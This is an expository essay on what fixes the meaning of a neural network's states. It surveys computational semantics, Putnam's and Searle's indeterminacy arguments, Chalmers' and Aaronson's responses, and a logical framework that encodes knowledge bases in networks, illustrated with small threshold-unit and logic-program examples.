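# Assigning meaning to learned functions: the problem and the candidate theories

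## What it means to give a learned function a meaning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training changes these settings gradually until the outputs are close to the ones the builders want. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can then compute every output exactly, but nobody can tell from the settings what the numbers stand for. One number might stand for "there is a cat in this picture", another for a cat's ear, and another for nothing at all, and the arithmetic would be the same in each case. A semantic assignment states what the function's inputs, outputs or internal states stand for. An interpretation map is the rule that produces this assignment by matching states of the network to meanings. Logicians, philosophers of mind and machine-learning researchers have proposed several kinds of interpretation map, and they disagree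 about what would make one of them right.

### The function and its states

A network consists of units, also called neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. Each connection between units has a weight. To compute its new activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant (the unit's bias), and passes the total through a fixed transfer function. Most networks arrange their units in layers, with an input layer for the data, an output layer for the answer, and hidden layers in between. The state of a network with n units is the vector of their n activations at one moment. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025), six units that only take the values 0 and 1 have 2⁶ = 64 possible states.

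Training changes a network's weights and biases. The learned function is the resulting mapping from inputs to outputs, together with the intermediate states the network computes along the way. The definition includes the intermediate states because two networks can produce the same output for every input but compute it through quite different intermediate states.

The smallest useful example is a single threshold unit with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Both weights are 1, the bias is −2, and the transfer function is a step:

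y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

The example unit outputs 1 only for the input (1, 1). *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes units of this kind with M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N conditions are true. The example is a 2-of-2 unit, and changing its bias to −1 would make it a 1-of-2 unit. The natural name for the 2-of-2 unit is AND, but it is equally an OR unit if we read 0 as "true".

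Most real networks have continuous activations, such as 0.32 or 0.87. To read a unit as true or false, a researcher must first choose a cut-off, and Labaf, Hitzler and Evans describe theirs as arbitrary in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*. The researcher has therefore already made an interpretive choice before saying what the unit represents, such as a cat.

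### Three senses of "semantics"

Computer science already has a notion of semantics that applies to learned functions without difficulty. *Meaning and Reference in Programming Languages* (2025) sets out the main versions. In operational semantics, the meaning of an instruction is the change it makes to the machine's state. For example, a := E means that the machine computes the value of E and stores it under a. In denotational semantics, the meaning is a mathematical function from input states to output states. By either standard, a trained network has a complete semantics as soon as training ends. The operational meaning of the threshold unit is "multiply, add, compare", and its denotation is a truth table with four rows.

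But the same article concludes that if this kind of semantics refers to anything, it refers to the machine's internal operations and not to the outside world. A program can represent a weather system, but not because of the semantics of its programming language. *Computational Reflections*, a book manuscript on the foundations of computing, extends the point with the example of a memory in two halves. Changing the contents of either half while holding the other fixed changes the machine's behaviour. People describe varying one half as running the same program on different data, and varying the other as running different programs on the same data, but nothing in the bit patterns marks either half as the program.

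What the states stand for is therefore a separate question, and most of the dispute is about it. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) define semantics as the relation between a sign and what it signifies, which need not be sharply defined. In their view, whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activation correlates with whiskers. They also complain that writers on deep learning use "semantics" loosely, sometimes for features that a person would recognise and sometimes for any internal way of dividing up the data.

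The remaining sense of "meaning" is a description that a person can understand. Whether a state has such a description is a separate question from what it stands for. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that he often asks his students for the meaning of the word "red", and the question always stumps them. They know which things are red but cannot put the meaning into words. A hidden unit could likewise stand for something definite that nobody has a phrase for. A description can also be clear and short but false.

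Browne and Swift show that readable explanations depend on inputs that already mean something. Suppose we search for the input x′ nearest to x that a classifier f puts in a different class. If x is a loan application, the search might return "your income was £30,000; had it been £45,000, you would have got the loan", and people accept that as an explanation. If x is a photograph, the same search returns an adversarial example, a picture with changes too faint to notice that the network confidently misclassifies. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the loan-style explanation, attribute the difference partly to how distance is measured, since work on adversarial examples tends to spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift answer that changing one pixel is often enough to flip a classification, and that this explains nothing either. They argue that the difference arises because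 people understand income but not the redness of one pixel, even though both inputs are vectors of numbers. This seems right, and it means that even the best explaining algorithm can't remove the need to know what the numbers stand for.

### Where meaning comes from in software, and from labels

Ordinary programs rarely raise this problem, because programmers write meaning into them throughout the code. In *How Many Realities Fit Into a Program?*, Speicher, Nonnen and Mügge distinguish the well-defined semantics that governs what the machine does from the additional meaning that programmers put into names. For example, a programmer can see from the name SalesContract that a class models a contract. Renaming the class X17 throughout would remove that information without changing the machine's behaviour. Types similarly record that a variable holds a date and not a price.

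Specifications add a standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters calls from call centres. The app is specified to keep a blacklist of numbers and refuse any call from a number on it, so if it lets one of those calls through, the app is at fault. Following the philosopher Raymond Turner, the entry contrasts specifications with models. Engineers fix a system when it doesn't match its specification, but they fix a model when it doesn't match the system. A researcher's account of what a hidden unit stands for is a model in this sense. If the unit fires when the account predicts it won't, researchers usually amend the account, and it is then hard to see how the unit itself could ever be wrong.

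Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, argues against Turner that a program need not have a purpose. That may well be true, but most software that anyone wants to check comes with names and some statement of what it is for, and nobody wrote these for the individual weights of a network.

In supervised learning, where each training example comes with the desired answer, the labels stand in for part of the missing documentation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network that takes two pictures of handwritten digits and outputs whether the first digit is smaller than the second. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input layer has 1,568 units. The image format gives each input unit its meaning, which is the brightness of one pixel. The label "smaller than" gives the output unit its meaning. The label also makes error possible. For example, an output of 1 is a mistake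 if the first digit is 7 and the second is 3.

Labels cover only the training examples, and as d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, those examples don't logically determine the label of an unseen pair; learning methods assume that similar inputs get similar labels. Labels also don't assign meanings to hidden units, which builders add for computational power without intending them to mean anything. Browne and Swift reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found it unproven that a network which recognises cats must have formed intermediate features such as whiskers and paws, as early writers on deep learning often assumed. Their examples include a hidden unit that responds to many kinds of sports balls, which looks like a human category, and one that responds to an unfamiliar grouping of cats, foxes and cars.

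### Background knowledge

Whatever goes into a semantic assignment and is not in the function itself is background knowledge: labels, a vocabulary of concepts, the training data and its history, the environment in which the network runs. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, give a toy case of what it does. Suppose someone has extracted two rules from a network's inputs and outputs:

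- oak and q imply r
- maple and q imply r

Add the knowledge that oaks are trees and maples are trees, and one rule does the work of both:

- tree and q imply r

The example is adapted from Labaf and colleagues, who use apples and bananas instead of oaks and maples, with "is ripe" for q and "can be harvested" for r. The network behaves the same way on oaks and maples under either description. But the concept "tree" came from outside the function, which did not require it.

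Labaf and colleagues work out exactly what is lost when background knowledge is used to shorten rules. In networks where switching an input on never switches an output off, each function has exactly one set of rules free of redundancy if no background knowledge is used. With background knowledge, that set is no longer unique. For example, let the threshold unit's input x₁ mean "is an oak" and x₂ mean "is in leaf". Suppose we also know that oaks are trees and bear acorns, and that whatever is in leaf is alive and casts shade. Then "tree and alive", "tree and casts shade", "bears acorns and alive" and "bears acorns and casts shade" all reproduce the unit's behaviour on all four inputs. But they disagree about a beech, for which the unit has no input. In general, a single rule with n conditions, each with two such generalisations, has at least 2ⁿ equally good restatements, which is more than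 a million for n = 20.

Background knowledge can make explanations simpler or more complex, depending on the kind of explanation. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) studies two ways of explaining a single prediction, by a minimal set of input values that guarantees it or by a minimal set that would have to change to overturn it. Across three kinds of classifier, adding background rules could shrink the guaranteeing sets but made the overturning sets larger. This is probably because the rules exclude impossible combinations of inputs, so a guarantee has fewer cases to cover and needs fewer conditions, but fewer ways of changing the input remain possible.

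Sarker and colleagues tried the idea on photographs. They used a program that searches for short descriptions fitting one group of pictures and excluding another, with a vocabulary drawn from a general-purpose ontology (a formal hierarchy of concepts) of about 25,000 terms. Given three outdoor warehouse scenes to describe and three indoor ones to exclude, the program returned ten descriptions, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no ceiling". Each of these three is true of every outdoor scene and none of the indoor ones. In another run, it described warehouses, as opposed to workrooms, as containing neither furniture nor industrial supply. It needed the clause about supplies only because the ontology does not class shelves as furniture. It also described four mountain pictures as the ones that contain a body of water, since each happened to show a river or a lake.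 These tiny experiments are decent evidence that an explanation reflects the quirks of the vocabulary and the examples, but they are no evidence about what any network has learned, because Sarker and colleagues took the scene categories from an existing dataset and assumed that a trained network had produced them.

The mountain case also shows why the subject matters for checking AI systems. Suppose training had produced a mountain detector that actually responds to water. It would score perfectly on those four pictures but fail on a mountain without water, and ordinary testing would catch the fault only if someone thought to include such a picture. A correct reading of the hidden states would reveal the fault without that picture. An incorrect reading would be worse than none, particularly if engineers had built a safety monitor on a unit they took to mean "dangerous request".

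### Five tests for a theory of meaning

A theory of what fixes the meaning of a network's states should do at least the following.

1. It is not trivial. If any interpretation map is allowed, d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, any network can count as encoding any body of knowledge whatever. *Computational Reflections* makes the parallel remark about computing in general: drop all constraints on how machine states represent numbers, and even the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer can solve, becomes trivial to solve.
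2. It allows error. If x₁ means "oak" and takes the value 1 in front of a maple, the theory has to count this as a misrepresentation. A theory on which x₁ thereby comes to mean "oak or maple" has lost the distinction between meaning something and merely responding to it.
3. It gives a determinate answer, either one assignment or a family whose members differ only by a harmless relabelling. "Tree" and "bears acorns" do not differ harmlessly.
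4. Someone can compute the answer. Labaf and colleagues prove that listing every solution to their rule-extraction problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and they were working with plain propositional rules.
5. It helps to predict behaviour, on inputs beyond the ones that suggested the assignment. "Contains a body of water" fits the mountain pictures and would probably do badly on the next hundred.

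An assignment of meaning can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. The threshold unit's truth table is determinate, quick to compute and predicts the output perfectly, but it can never show the unit to be mistaken, because the unit always outputs what the table lists. Stipulation does allow for error. If someone declares that y = 1 means "the building is on fire", the assignment is determinate, requires no computation, and makes the unit mistaken whenever it outputs 1 and there is no fire. But the choice is arbitrary, because the same person could have declared any other meaning.

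## The argument that a function alone fixes no meaning

Declaring a meaning for a function is easy, and several philosophers of computing argue that the function itself rules out far fewer meanings than we would expect. The most radical argue that it rules out none. They mostly write about brains, rocks and electrical gates, but their arguments carry over to networks, because asking which step of which computation a physical state belongs to is much the same as asking what a vector of activations stands for.

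### One table, two gates

We can read the four rows of the threshold unit's truth table in two ways (T for true, F for false):

| x₁ | x₂ | y | 1 means true | 0 means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | T, T → T | F, F → F |

The fourth column is AND and the fifth is OR. The weights, bias and outputs are the same in both, so no further measurement of the unit could favour either reading.

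We could also choose the reading of each wire separately. Three wires with two readings each give eight combinations, which turn the table into eight different logical functions, including NAND ("not both") and NOR ("neither"). There are sixteen functions of two truth values, but relabelling can't produce the other eight, because one output in the unit's table differs from the other three and relabelling can't change that. For example, it can't produce XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, because XOR has two true outputs and two false ones.

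The same trick works on numbers. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe a device that adds. If we read each quantity x as 2ˣ, the inputs 2 and 3 become 4 and 8, the output 5 becomes 32, and the adder is a multiplier. Slide rules depend on this. The user adds two lengths and reads the total as a product on a logarithmic scale.

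### Regrouping the states

Relabelling keeps the states as they are and changes what they stand for. We can also change which physical differences count as differences of state at all. Papayannopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a gate that has two inputs and one output, each of which can sit in a low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) or high (7–10) range. The output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle in every other case. To use the gate for logic, someone has to sort three ranges into two truth values:

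| Counts as true | Counts as false | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 V | 0–6 V | XOR |
| 0–6 V | 7–10 V | XNOR (true when the inputs agree) |
| 4–10 V | 0–3 V | OR |
| 0–3 V | 4–10 V | AND |

Swapping the labels true and false turns OR into AND but never into XOR. To get XOR, we have to move the middle range into the other group. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call the choice of grouping functional indeterminacy and the choice of labels interpretative indeterminacy. OR and AND have the same grouping and differ only in their labels, though d'Avila Garcez and Odense cite the pair as a matter of how one groups the states.

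The physics does rule out some groupings. Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could, in theory, group the low and high ranges together, separate from the middle one. But this doesn't yield a function. Two high inputs give a middle output and two low inputs give a low one, so two inputs in the combined range could give either of two different results.

Regrouping matters for networks because most activations are continuous. Another of their examples is a device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages. With a cut-off at 0.5 volts, it behaves as an AND gate on the ranges they list. For example, inputs of 0.85 and 0.85 volts give about 0.72, above the cut-off, while 0.85 and 0.45 give about 0.38, below it. Without a cut-off the device is a multiplier, and if each voltage is read as its logarithm, it is an adder. The cut-off that Labaf and colleagues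 described as arbitrary is a choice of this kind. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf think that one structure of neurons could serve several cognitive functions, each through a different computation, so it may be a mistake to look for a single right answer.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

All the readings so far are consistent with the system's table of inputs and outputs. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a much stronger claim, that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a finite set of states with a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument as follows.

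1. Take a rock, the period from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps it has to go through ABABABA.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
3. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 2, these sets don't overlap.
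4. Define a new physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
5. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through abababa, so under this mapping it goes through ABABABA.
6. Given the rock's state and the outside influences on it, the laws of physics determine what it does next. So its being in state a causes it to go into state b.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. One runs the automaton on paper, writes its state next to each minute, and groups the minutes that have the same letter.

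Putnam accepted that the mapping for inputs and outputs can't be arbitrary. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. In Chalmers's example, one machine outputs zero whatever it receives, and another checks whether the number it receives is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, the simple machine also implements the prime-tester. This version of his claim matters most for learned functions, because it would let us read a network's hidden layers as carrying out any procedure that produces the right outputs.

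Searle makes a similar claim less formally in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same form as the program. A big enough wall, he says, would be running every program. Searle doesn't construct the mapping, and he grants that a stricter definition of computation, with conditions on causal relations and programmability, could probably exclude the wall. Even then, he argues, computation would depend on an observer. A carburettor can be brass or steel and is a carburettor because of its physical effects, whereas something is a computer only because someone assigns 0s and 1s to its states. He concludes that physical facts alone never determine a system's computational states.

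Putnam also made an argument about words, which starts from sentences instead of physical states. Suppose three trees are named Alba, Bruno and Cora, and only Alba is an oak. We can reinterpret the language so that each name refers to the next tree, with "Cora" referring to the first, and shift every predicate in the same way. "Alba" then refers to the second tree, and "is an oak" applies only to the second tree. "Alba is an oak" is still true and "Bruno is an oak" is still false.

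Let π be any one-to-one rearrangement of the objects. Let each name that referred to r now refer to π(r), and let each predicate that applied to x now apply to π(x), with relations changed in the same way. Then P(n) is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. "And", "or" and "not" depend only on truth values, and "all" and "some" range over the same objects as before, so every sentence keeps its truth value. A training process that only marked whole sentences as true or false therefore could not settle what the words in them refer to. Newman's objection to structural theories of meaning relies on a similar rearrangement.

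### What Chalmers's conditions exclude

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping fits only what happened on one occasion, so in his terms it matches the rock to a trace of the automaton rather than to the automaton itself. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go into b whenever it was in a, however it had got there. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that the mapping doesn't cover. Step 6 doesn't fix this, because it assumes that we know the outside influences during the next minute, which comes close to assuming the next state. The automaton may also have states that it doesn't visit on this run, such as a C that leads to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers doesn't object to a and b being unnatural lumps, since he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

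Chalmers then finds ways around his own objection. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Write [i, j] for clock state i and dial state j. With the dial at 1, map [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on to the states that the automaton actually visits. If it never visits some state C, map [1,2] to C, [2,2] to the next state, D, and continue until every state is mapped. All the required transitions would now happen, including those that never came up in the actual run. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

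The clock fails for automata that take inputs, because it runs the same way whatever the inputs are, but a recording device can replace it. If the system keeps a complete record of its inputs, we can map each record to whatever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The machine that always outputs zero then implements the prime-tester, provided it has a recorder and a dial.

Chalmers's final condition replaces the single state with a list of component states, each in its own physical region and each with a rule for how it changes given the others. The rules must hold for every combination of component states. The recorder fails this condition, because a component that stores only its own history can't respond correctly when we combine it with different neighbours. A system built to get around the condition would need every component to copy all the others at every step.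 With three components, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

This rules out the rock and the wall as implementations of any automaton of interest, though Chalmers admits two gaps. First, the exploding system is still logically possible and counts as an implementation, which he thinks is wrong. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition but doesn't work the idea out. Second, requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move one variable between locations. A similar problem arises in any network that spreads one variable over many units.

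In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by retreating to the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. This may trouble someone who thinks running the right program is enough to have a mind, but it matters much less for assigning meanings to a network, because a trace gives no prediction about the next input.

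The threshold unit passes all of Chalmers's tests on both readings. It would respond reliably to all four inputs, even any that never occur, and its inputs and output are separate parts. Swapping the labels changes none of this. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues more generally that the theories designed to block Putnam's argument still allow a single system to implement different complex automata at once. Chalmers readily accepts this, because he wanted to show that not everything implements everything, and he did. But an engineer still can't use his tests to determine whether an alarm goes off when both sensors trip or when either does.

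### How much of the work the mapping does

Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), suggests a different test, which rules out the cases that Chalmers's test does not. His example is a waterfall with n possible initial states, s₁ to sₙ, which the laws of physics carry to n different final states, t₁ to tₙ. If we choose any rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n, and label each sᵢ with i and each tᵢ with σ(i), then the waterfall computes σ, which could be a table of good chess moves.

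Suppose someone wants to use the waterfall to choose chess moves. They need one procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another that reads a good move off the final state. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't, and that uses similar time and memory. If he is right, all the chess computation happens in the mapping, regardless of who is looking.

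Computer scientists had already met this difficulty when they were defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The natural definition is that a problem is hardest if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. But if the translator can run any polynomial-time program, every problem qualifies, because the translator can solve the original problem without using the supposedly hardest one. The usual remedy is to use a weaker translator, such as one whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes more generally that a claim of equivalence between two computations has content only if the translation needs less computing power than either of them.

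Putnam's mapping fails this test because we can't tell which minutes to group together until we have run the automaton. The recorder's mapping also fails, since it takes a list of inputs and works out which state the automaton would be in after them. The exploding system seems to fail for the same reason. Chalmers had to leave these cases open or add conditions to exclude them, so I think the complexity test better explains what is wrong with them.

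Aaronson's claim about waterfalls is a conjecture. It also assumes a reasonable way of encoding physical states as strings of bits, though Aaronson answers that every computational problem assumes some encoding. (If numbers were written as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial.) A more serious limit is that complexity theory concerns problems that grow without bound, while a trained network has a fixed size. Aaronson notes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is formally just a constant. Applying the test to a network therefore requires choosing a specific limit on how much computation the mapping may use. Without some limit, the original problem returns, as in the later theorem that any network aligns with any algorithm, or in the logical framework's trivial encoding map.

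Limiting the complexity of the mapping doesn't separate AND from OR, because the mapping between them takes almost no computation. If a unit is read as an AND gate, adding a NOT gate to each of its three wires makes a working OR gate. None of the NOT gates combines two inputs, so the unit does that computing on either reading.

### Parts, purposes and contents

Mechanistic accounts of computation require more than a matching pattern of causes. In the versions that Papayannopoulos and colleagues survey, a system's computational structure is usually the one that contributes stably to its goal, such as what it was built to do. A wall has no parts that do word processing for anyone, so it isn't running WordStar. For the gate with three voltage ranges, Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo say that the real computation is the full nine-row table, and that XOR and OR are coarser descriptions of it, produced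 by merging ranges. Piccinini instead says that which computation the gate performs depends on how the system interacts with its surroundings.

The nine-row answer doesn't settle whether a gate computes AND or OR. Dewhurst concedes that a gate's logical status is indeterminate until someone identifies what its states represent. He and Coelho Mollo reply that the choice between AND and OR isn't part of the computation. That use of "computation" is defensible, but it leaves the question of meaning for another theory to answer.

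Semantic accounts use the content of a device's states to determine which function it computes. According to Shagrir, the three-range gate implements all of its structures simultaneously but typically computes only one of them, and the content of its states determines which. If 1 stands for "true", the threshold unit computes AND. This settles which function is computed, but it can't help someone who hoped to derive the content from the computation, because the content has to be fixed first.

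The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content isn't needed even here. Her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses his example of a system that moves an arm when either or both of two sensors are stimulated. The threshold unit can do this if a stimulated sensor sends 0, an idle one sends 1, and an output of 0 moves the arm. If we reverse the wiring, so that a stimulated sensor sends 1 and an output of 1 moves the arm, the arm moves only when both sensors are stimulated. Shagrir thinks content determines which computation the system performs, while Egan thinks external causal facts are enough. I think Egan's answer assumes less for the arm, but both answers rely on something outside the unit, and a file of weights contains neither sensors nor an arm.

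In practice, researchers know more than the bare dynamics. *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, by the same three philosophers as the paper on voltages, argues that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out a computational description. For a network, the obvious starting point is the inputs. Suppose we know that x₁ = 1 when the thing in front of the camera is an oak, and x₂ = 1 when it is in leaf. Then y = 1 for oaks in leaf and y = 0 for everything else. We can still call either value "true", but the choice is now harmless, because "it is an oak and in leaf" and "it is not an oak or not in leaf" divide the cases in the same way. The two readings would disagree about the world only if we kept the sentences fixed and changed which number makes them true, and what we know about the inputs rules that out.

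The light that reaches the camera's lens ties x₁ to oaks. Putnam would object that any account of this connection is just more sentences, which we can reinterpret like the rest. I don't think this objection works against a camera, because reinterpreting our description of the light doesn't change the light's path. But the connection covers only the inputs and whatever we can define from them. It doesn't determine whether a hidden unit that is active for exactly the oaks in the training pictures stands for oaks, for acorns, or for nothing.

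## Meaning as truth conditions in a logic

Logicians usually identify the meaning of a sentence with the conditions under which it is true. Understanding "every oak here is in leaf" means knowing which situations would make it true and which would make it false. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) extends this idea to neural networks. It matches each state of a network to the situations that fit it, then identifies which sentences are true in the situations matched to the states where the network settles. The article contains the full definitions behind the later survey by d'Avila Garcez and Odense. It is mainly for engineers who want to build known facts into a network, but the definitions apply equally well to interpreting a network that has already been trained.

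### From states to interpretations

The simplest case is propositional logic. Its smallest parts are atoms such as A, B and C, which are each true or false. An interpretation gives every atom a truth value. A knowledge base is a set of sentences, and its models are the interpretations that make all of them true. For example, if A and B are the only atoms, the knowledge base "A or B; not B" has one model, in which A is true and B is false. A knowledge base L entails another, L′, if every model of L is also a model of L′.

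To connect a network with a logic, we first choose an encoding map i, which takes each state x of the network to a set of interpretations i(x). We need a set because a state usually doesn't fix the truth value of every atom. If a network has neurons for A and B only, the state (0, 1) maps to every interpretation in which A is false and B is true, whatever the value of C. The map must also ignore hidden units, so two states that differ only in those units get the same interpretations. This is a serious restriction for researchers interested in internal states. They can declare a hidden unit visible and propose an atom for it, but the framework is no help in choosing the atom.

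Odense and d'Avila Garcez use only a network's limit states, X_inf, because a network passes through many of its states only once. A state x is a limit state if there is some starting point from which the network keeps returning to x, or keeps getting closer to it, however long it runs. In a network with finitely many states, the limit states are the stable states, which the network never leaves, and the states that belong to a cycle. The framework does not cover networks that behave chaotically.

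Each limit state now has its own set of interpretations. An aggregation function, Agg, combines these sets into one:

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf})

In all their examples, Agg is union or intersection. The main definitions are as follows, where M_L is the set of models of L.

- A network N is a neural model of L if M_N is not empty and every interpretation in M_N is a model of L.
- N is a semantic encoding of L if it is a neural model of L and, for every knowledge base L′, L entails L′ exactly when M_N ⊆ M_L′.
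- A class of networks and a logic are semantically equivalent if every knowledge base in the logic has a semantic encoding in the class, and every network in the class is a semantic encoding of some knowledge base.

A neural model never contradicts L but may add to it, whereas a semantic encoding adds nothing. Researchers usually prove that N is a semantic encoding by showing that M_N = M_L. This equality can't serve as the definition because, in first-order logic, a knowledge base with an infinite model has models of every infinite size, which are too many to form a set.

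### Two small networks

The first example is a network for three statements: C if A, C if B, and A. It has four neurons with values 0 and 1, and each switches on when its total input is at least 0. Neuron A has a bias of 1 and no incoming connections, so it is always on after the first update. Neuron B has a bias of −1 and no incoming connections, so it is always off. A hidden neuron h receives A and B with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, which makes it a 1-of-2 unit. Neuron C receives h with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it copies h. All four update at the same time:

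| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network reaches (1, 0, 1, 1) from every starting state and then stays there. If 1 means true, this state makes A true, B false and C true. This assignment is the only model of the three statements if we read them as a logic program, a kind of knowledge base in which an atom is true only if some rule makes it true. No rule makes B true, so B is false. The network is therefore a semantic encoding of the program.

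In ordinary propositional logic, the same statements have a second model, in which B is also true. The network is then only a neural model, because its limit state makes "not B" true, which the statements don't entail. So whether the network encodes exactly these statements, or these statements and one more, depends on which logic we use to read it, and the weights don't determine which logic to use.

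The definition also doesn't depend on how a network reaches its limit states. Suppose we remove h and all the connections, and give A and C a bias of 1 and B a bias of −1. The new network settles at once with A on, B off and C on. It is also a semantic encoding of the program, including "C if A", even though A has no effect on C.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove a theorem with a stricter condition that does distinguish the two networks. Let T be the operation of applying every rule of the program once. The condition requires that updating the network and then mapping its state always gives the same interpretation as mapping the state and then applying T. The original network meets this condition if we count two updates as one step. For example, if everything is off at the start, applying the rules once makes A true and leaves C false, and so do two updates of the network. The network without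 connections fails because it turns C on immediately. This condition is only part of the theorem's sufficient test for a semantic encoding, but it is a better guide to what a network computes than the definition is.

The second example has two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1, and a connection to the other with weight −1.5. From (0, 0), each neuron's total input is 2, so both switch on. From (1, 1), each total is 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both switch off. The other two states lead to (1, 1), so the network always ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

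The state (0, 0) maps to the interpretations in which A and B are both false, and (1, 1) to those in which both are true. The union of the two sets contains every interpretation in which A and B have the same truth value, so under union the network is a semantic encoding of "A if and only if B". The intersection is empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, under intersection the network would count as a neural model of every knowledge base if the definition didn't exclude this case.

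Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare the alternation to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube pointing first one way and then the other. Union is right when each limit state is a complete account of how things might be, while intersection is right when each state gives one piece of a single account. We have to know which kind of state we have before we can aggregate them.

### How much freedom the map has

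Both examples use what Odense and d'Avila Garcez call a neurons-as-atoms map, which pairs each atom with one visible neuron and has a function g from activation values to truth values. Because g is the same for every neuron, it removes most of the ambiguity of the threshold unit that could be read as eight different logical functions. If we hold the unit's inputs at each of the four possible combinations in turn, its limit states are the four rows of its truth table. The unit encodes "y if and only if x₁ and x₂" when g(1) = true, and "y if and only if x₁ or x₂" when g(1) = false. A single g excludes the other six functions because they required different readings on different wires.

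AND and OR both remain possible readings. We could forbid g(1) = false, but only by stipulation. Another theorem explains why the two are hard to separate. Suppose two logics correspond, interpretation by interpretation and sentence by sentence, in a way that preserves truth and entailment. Then a network that encodes a knowledge base in one logic also encodes its counterpart in the other, provided we allow the translated map. Propositional logic corresponds to itself in this way if we swap true with false and replace each atom with its negation. So every neurons-as-atoms encoding in propositional logic has a counterpart with the truth values reversed.

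Neurons-as-atoms maps don't have enough neurons for first-order logic, which describes individual objects. Its atoms apply a predicate to objects, as in Oak(a), and its quantifiers "for all" and "there is" range over a domain of objects. Applying two predicates like Oak to four trees gives eight atoms, and an infinite domain gives infinitely many.

A distributed-atoms map avoids this by using some neurons to pick out the objects and others to give the truth values. In one example, whose two predicates I have renamed "is an oak" and "bears acorns", two input neurons represent four trees: (1, 1) is tree a, (1, 0) is b, (0, 1) is c and (0, 0) is d. Two output neurons, one for each predicate, switch on if either input is on. The limit state for tree a therefore means that a is an oak and bears acorns, but does not determine anything about the other trees. Intersecting all four limit states gives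 a single interpretation, in which a, b and c are oaks that bear acorns, while d is not an oak and bears none. Four neurons are thus enough to settle all eight atoms. Taking the union would give the wrong result, because the state for a is compatible with d being an oak.

Even in a distributed-atoms map, each predicate has its own output neuron. We can also choose the codes for the trees freely. If we swap the codes for a and d, the same network encodes that b, c and d are oaks and a is not.

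### A labelled dataset as a knowledge base

In a trained classifier, the input codes don't have to be arbitrary, because each input can stand for itself. Let the domain be all possible input vectors. Give each picture x in the dataset a name, c_x, and turn each label into a predicate. If the first training picture has the label "cat" and the second has the label "dog", the training set becomes a knowledge base, L_train, that begins:

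Cat(c₁), Dog(c₂), ...

The test set becomes a second knowledge base, L_test, in the same way. For any picture in the input neurons, the "cat" output neuron gives the truth value of Cat. Intersecting over all possible inputs gives one interpretation, which labels every picture the network could receive. If this interpretation agrees with all the training labels, the network is a neural model of L_train.

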